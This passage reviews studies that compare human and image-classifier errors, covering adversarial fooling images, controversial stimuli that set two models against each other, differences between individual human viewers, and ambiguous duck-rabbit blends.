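Agreement on which pictures are missed also depends on how difficult the pictures are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded distorted pictures by how much they lowered human accuracy. People tended to fail on the same pictures as one another when the distortion was moderate, but this agreement collapsed when the distortion was so strong that everyone was guessing. On mildly distorted pictures, people were more consistent with one another than with the models about which pictures they missed. But when a person and a model missed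 the same picture, several models gave the person's wrong label almost as often as another person would. A model can apparently confuse the same categories as people do, but on different pictures.

Error consistency is uninformative when an attack makes the classifier wrong about every picture. The classifier's accuracy is then $p_1 = 0$, so the observed and expected agreement both equal the human error rate, and the score is zero however people answer. Studies of such attacks have to compare the wrong answers that people give with those the classifier gives.

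### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns built from scratch to make a network confidently name an object in them. AlexNet, for instance, labelled one golden blob a bagel. In every experiment except 3b, Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had labelled the picture and asked them to guess its answer. In Experiment 3b, they asked only "What is this?"

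The original study reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than expected by chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant matched the machine.

| Experiment | Pictures and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
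| 1 | Fooling images; the machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Fooling images; the machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | Fooling images; 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | Same, but "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | Patterns like television static; eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Perturbed handwritten digits; nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
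| 6 | Photographs with a small perturbed patch; two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | Objects with an adversarial texture; two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two percentages can differ so much because a participant needed very few matches to count as agreeing with the machine. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would meet this standard blindfolded. The actual figures of 88% and 90% are far higher, so people did better than guessing. But none of the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on half of the pictures.

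A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. For example, the picture that the network called a chainlink fence looks like one. On 21 of the 48 pictures in Experiment 3a, agreement was no better than chance, and on three quarters of them people's most common answer differed from the network's.

Guessing a machine's label for an image is also different from being misled by the image. Someone can work out that a machine labelled a golden blob a bagel without believing that it is one. The experiment with digits shows the difference most clearly, because participants could not choose the original digit. A person who clearly saw a 4 had to guess which other digit the machine might have assigned, so whatever they answered, they had not misread the image.

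Experiment 3b comes closer than the guessing version to measuring people's own judgments, and its result was almost identical. But people still had to pick one of 48 labels and could not say that the picture showed nothing. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of these pictures. A fooling image also contains no object for people to misname, so the experiments do not show how many errors people and machines share.

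People can predict a machine's errors on adversarial images to some extent. When choosing between two labels, they guessed the machine's answer about three times in four for the photographs with a patch. With nine digits to choose from, they were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Predicting a car's mistakes with that accuracy would help a driver very little.

### What happens with better alternatives

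Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people had matched colours and simple shapes to whichever label fitted best. If so, their agreement with the network should fall when several labels fit. For one picture, a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, they offered "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". A hundred people judged ten fooling images with competing alternatives like these, and another hundred judged the same images with random alternatives. Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident with all thousand ImageNet labels available.

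The team picked the competing labels by eye to tempt people away from the network's answer, so 28.5% is no more neutral than 49.8%. But the competing labels match the network's task more closely, since the network could also have output "lighter" or "missile" but did not.

Their second experiment kept random alternatives but changed the pictures. A separate group of people looked at five fooling images for each of ten categories and chose the one most like the category and the one least like it. People who saw the best examples agreed with the network's labels well above chance, while those who saw the worst examples agreed significantly below chance, although the network's confidence was the same for both sets. If the network's representation of a penguin resembled the human one, any picture it labelled a penguin with high confidence should have looked at least a little like a penguin to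 people.

How often people agreed with the network depended heavily on the type of picture. With ten labels to choose from, people matched the network on about 26% of images that fooled networks trained on ImageNet. For images that fooled networks trained on handwritten digits, agreement was close to the chance level of 10%, and for the noisiest kind it was no different from chance. In another experiment, people chose which of three new static-like patterns, generated using AlexNet and ResNet-18, matched a category. Overall agreement was at chance, and no single picture produced agreement significantly above it.

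These results might only show that some attacks exploit the quirks of one network. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people would generally see the resemblance if an attack was visible, transferred well and fooled a system with human-level accuracy. Dujmović and colleagues tested the part about transfer in their last experiment, using 20 pictures that nearly all of ten networks labelled confidently and in the same way. People again did well when the alternative labels were random, but when the alternatives were competing ones, they chose the networks' label less often than chance. Pairs of networks agreed on more than 90% of these pictures, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. The experiment doesn't fully test the conjecture, because the ten networks included old and small ones, but it does show that people won't necessarily see a resemblance just because an attack transfers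 between networks.

Both teams' results are consistent with the view that some fooling images contain colours or textures that people also associate with the network's label. These features are enough for people to prefer that label to a random alternative, but seldom enough for them to single it out. Excusing a network's errors on the grounds that people share them would require much more agreement than this.

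### Pictures that divide two models

A fooling image is a weak test in one respect, because a researcher has to decide what the right answer would have been. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid this by building pictures on which two models disagree. Suppose model A is to see a 7 and model B a 3. The search starts from random noise and changes the picture $x$ to raise

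$$\min\left\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\,\right\}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the digit. The smaller of the two numbers is high only if both models are confident, so success means a confident disagreement. (The version they used also requires each model to reject the other's digit.) Whatever the picture shows, at least one model must be wrong. No original label has to survive the search, so the problem of invalid images does not arise.

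Ordinary photographs are much less useful for telling models apart. Two models that are each right on 95% of the pictures must give the same answer on at least 90% of them, so a person who agrees with one model will usually agree with the other.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits using 100 ordinary pictures and 720 controversial ones, each designed to make two models disagree. Thirty people rated how probable each digit was for each picture, and could rate them all unlikely. Sixty others rated pictures in the same way for a comparison of seven CIFAR-10 models. People mostly saw nothing recognisable in pictures designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, which is evidence against both classifiers. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what pictures of each class look like, instead of or as well as learning to tell the classes apart.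 On the CIFAR-10 pictures, robustly trained models were the next best.

The average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. The models' ranking also depended on the pictures. The model that best predicted people's responses to digits overall did worse than ordinary classifiers on ordinary digits, so agreement with people on everyday pictures does not guarantee agreement on strange ones.

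The classifier's errors on the unrecognisable pictures can be defended, because its designers trained it to tell dogs from trucks, not to detect pictures that contain neither, and it had to give some answer. Reznik, Golan and colleagues removed much of that defence by searching among the outputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. The resulting pictures may look odd, but they contain forms that people can usually assign to a class.

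One study used four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, a search adjusted an image generator's input until the two disagreed, with one labelling the picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Eight classes and six pairs of classifiers yielded 1,008 pictures. Ten people judged each picture at their own pace, choosing between the two disputed labels and reporting whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

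| Who predicted a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on pictures built to set them against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures built from the other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all pictures | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other people | About 86% |

When two classifiers give opposite answers, their agreement with people must average about 50%, but one could still match people better than the other. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with a realistic amount of noise. That classifier predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices, even on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. No classifier came near this with real people. Even when people said they were certain,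 the four classifiers matched their choices only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time. By a finer measure that took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks weakly resembled people.

The other pictures, which did not single out the classifier being tested, give a fairer comparison with people. On these, all four classifiers did better than chance but worse than the majority vote of other people. The 17 further models, which were not used to make the pictures, showed the same pattern. On average they fell 14 points short of the agreement between two people (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0 points). If guessing gives 50% agreement, the models were about 35% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and people were about 63% of the way. Judged by the majority vote, robust classifiers therefore make many errors that most people do not.

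More robust models did not agree with people more closely. With only 17 models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but its results do not suggest that making models more robust will make their errors more like people's. Robust training controls a classifier's answers on images close to ordinary photographs. The pictures in this study are not close to ordinary photographs, so the training leaves the classifier's answers on them largely to chance.

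### Which person sets the standard

Two people in the study by Reznik and colleagues disagreed on nearly one picture in five. If one person's answers were the standard, another attentive person would regularly fail it. People can differ much more than this. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, ten people had accuracies between 59% and 84%. Their error consistency averaged 0.489 over all 45 pairs, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A classifier that scored 0.3 with one of these people would resemble that person more than some of the other participants did.

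This makes it easy to find an excuse by choosing the right human. If each of 20 viewers misnames 5% of pictures, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them misnames a given picture is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Someone defending a classifier could then find human company for most of its errors, though each viewer is right 95% of the time.

Some disagreement comes from lapses and some from lasting differences between people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to elicit the lasting differences. They generated digits near the boundary where a network changes its answer, or where two networks disagree, and asked people to name them. After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing checks, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures. Participants' answers varied for more than half of the pictures.

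That is only about six answers for each picture, each from a different person. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as dividing people between two intended digits if the two together received at least 80% of answers and each received at least 10%. With six answers, a single careless click can satisfy the 10% condition. Their modelling is more convincing. Further training on the group's answers improved a network's predictions of people's choices by about 20 percentage points. Training on one individual's answers added about 5 more, and helped for 241 of the 246 participants. People therefore have consistent habits of their own, but most of what the network could learn about human judgment was common to the group, so a standard based on typical viewers is possible, at least for digits.

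Wei and colleagues also used the models of two individuals to generate pictures on which the two should disagree, and report that this worked better than a random baseline. This is a first step towards aiming an attack at one particular person, which Reznik and colleagues consider hard to do.

Even a typical viewer gives no clear verdict on some pictures. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, took up the old drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. They had an image generator blend the two ideas in different proportions and made 300 pictures. If $\alpha$ is the share of "rabbit" in the blend, they described the answers by the curve

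$$P(\text{rabbit} \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha - \alpha_0)}}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the blend at which both answers are equally likely, and $\beta$ measures how abruptly the answers change around it. Eight classifiers tested on the same pictures generally changed their answers more abruptly than people did, and they started to favour "rabbit" at blends where people still tended to say "duck". People's boundary lay closer to an even blend. The difference was similar but smaller for pictures that blended elephants and rabbits.

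Hu and colleagues cannot say whose boundary is correct, because an even blend is a setting of the generator, not a fact about what the picture shows. But their curves do allow a more careful use of the human standard. Where viewers divide about equally, neither "duck" nor "rabbit" is an error for a person or a machine. Suppose people's boundary is at 0.5 and a classifier's is at 0.4. The classifier labels a blend of 0.49 "rabbit", and so do nearly half of the viewers. It also labels a blend of 0.41 "rabbit", but fewer viewers agree, and how many fewer depends on how steep the human curve is.
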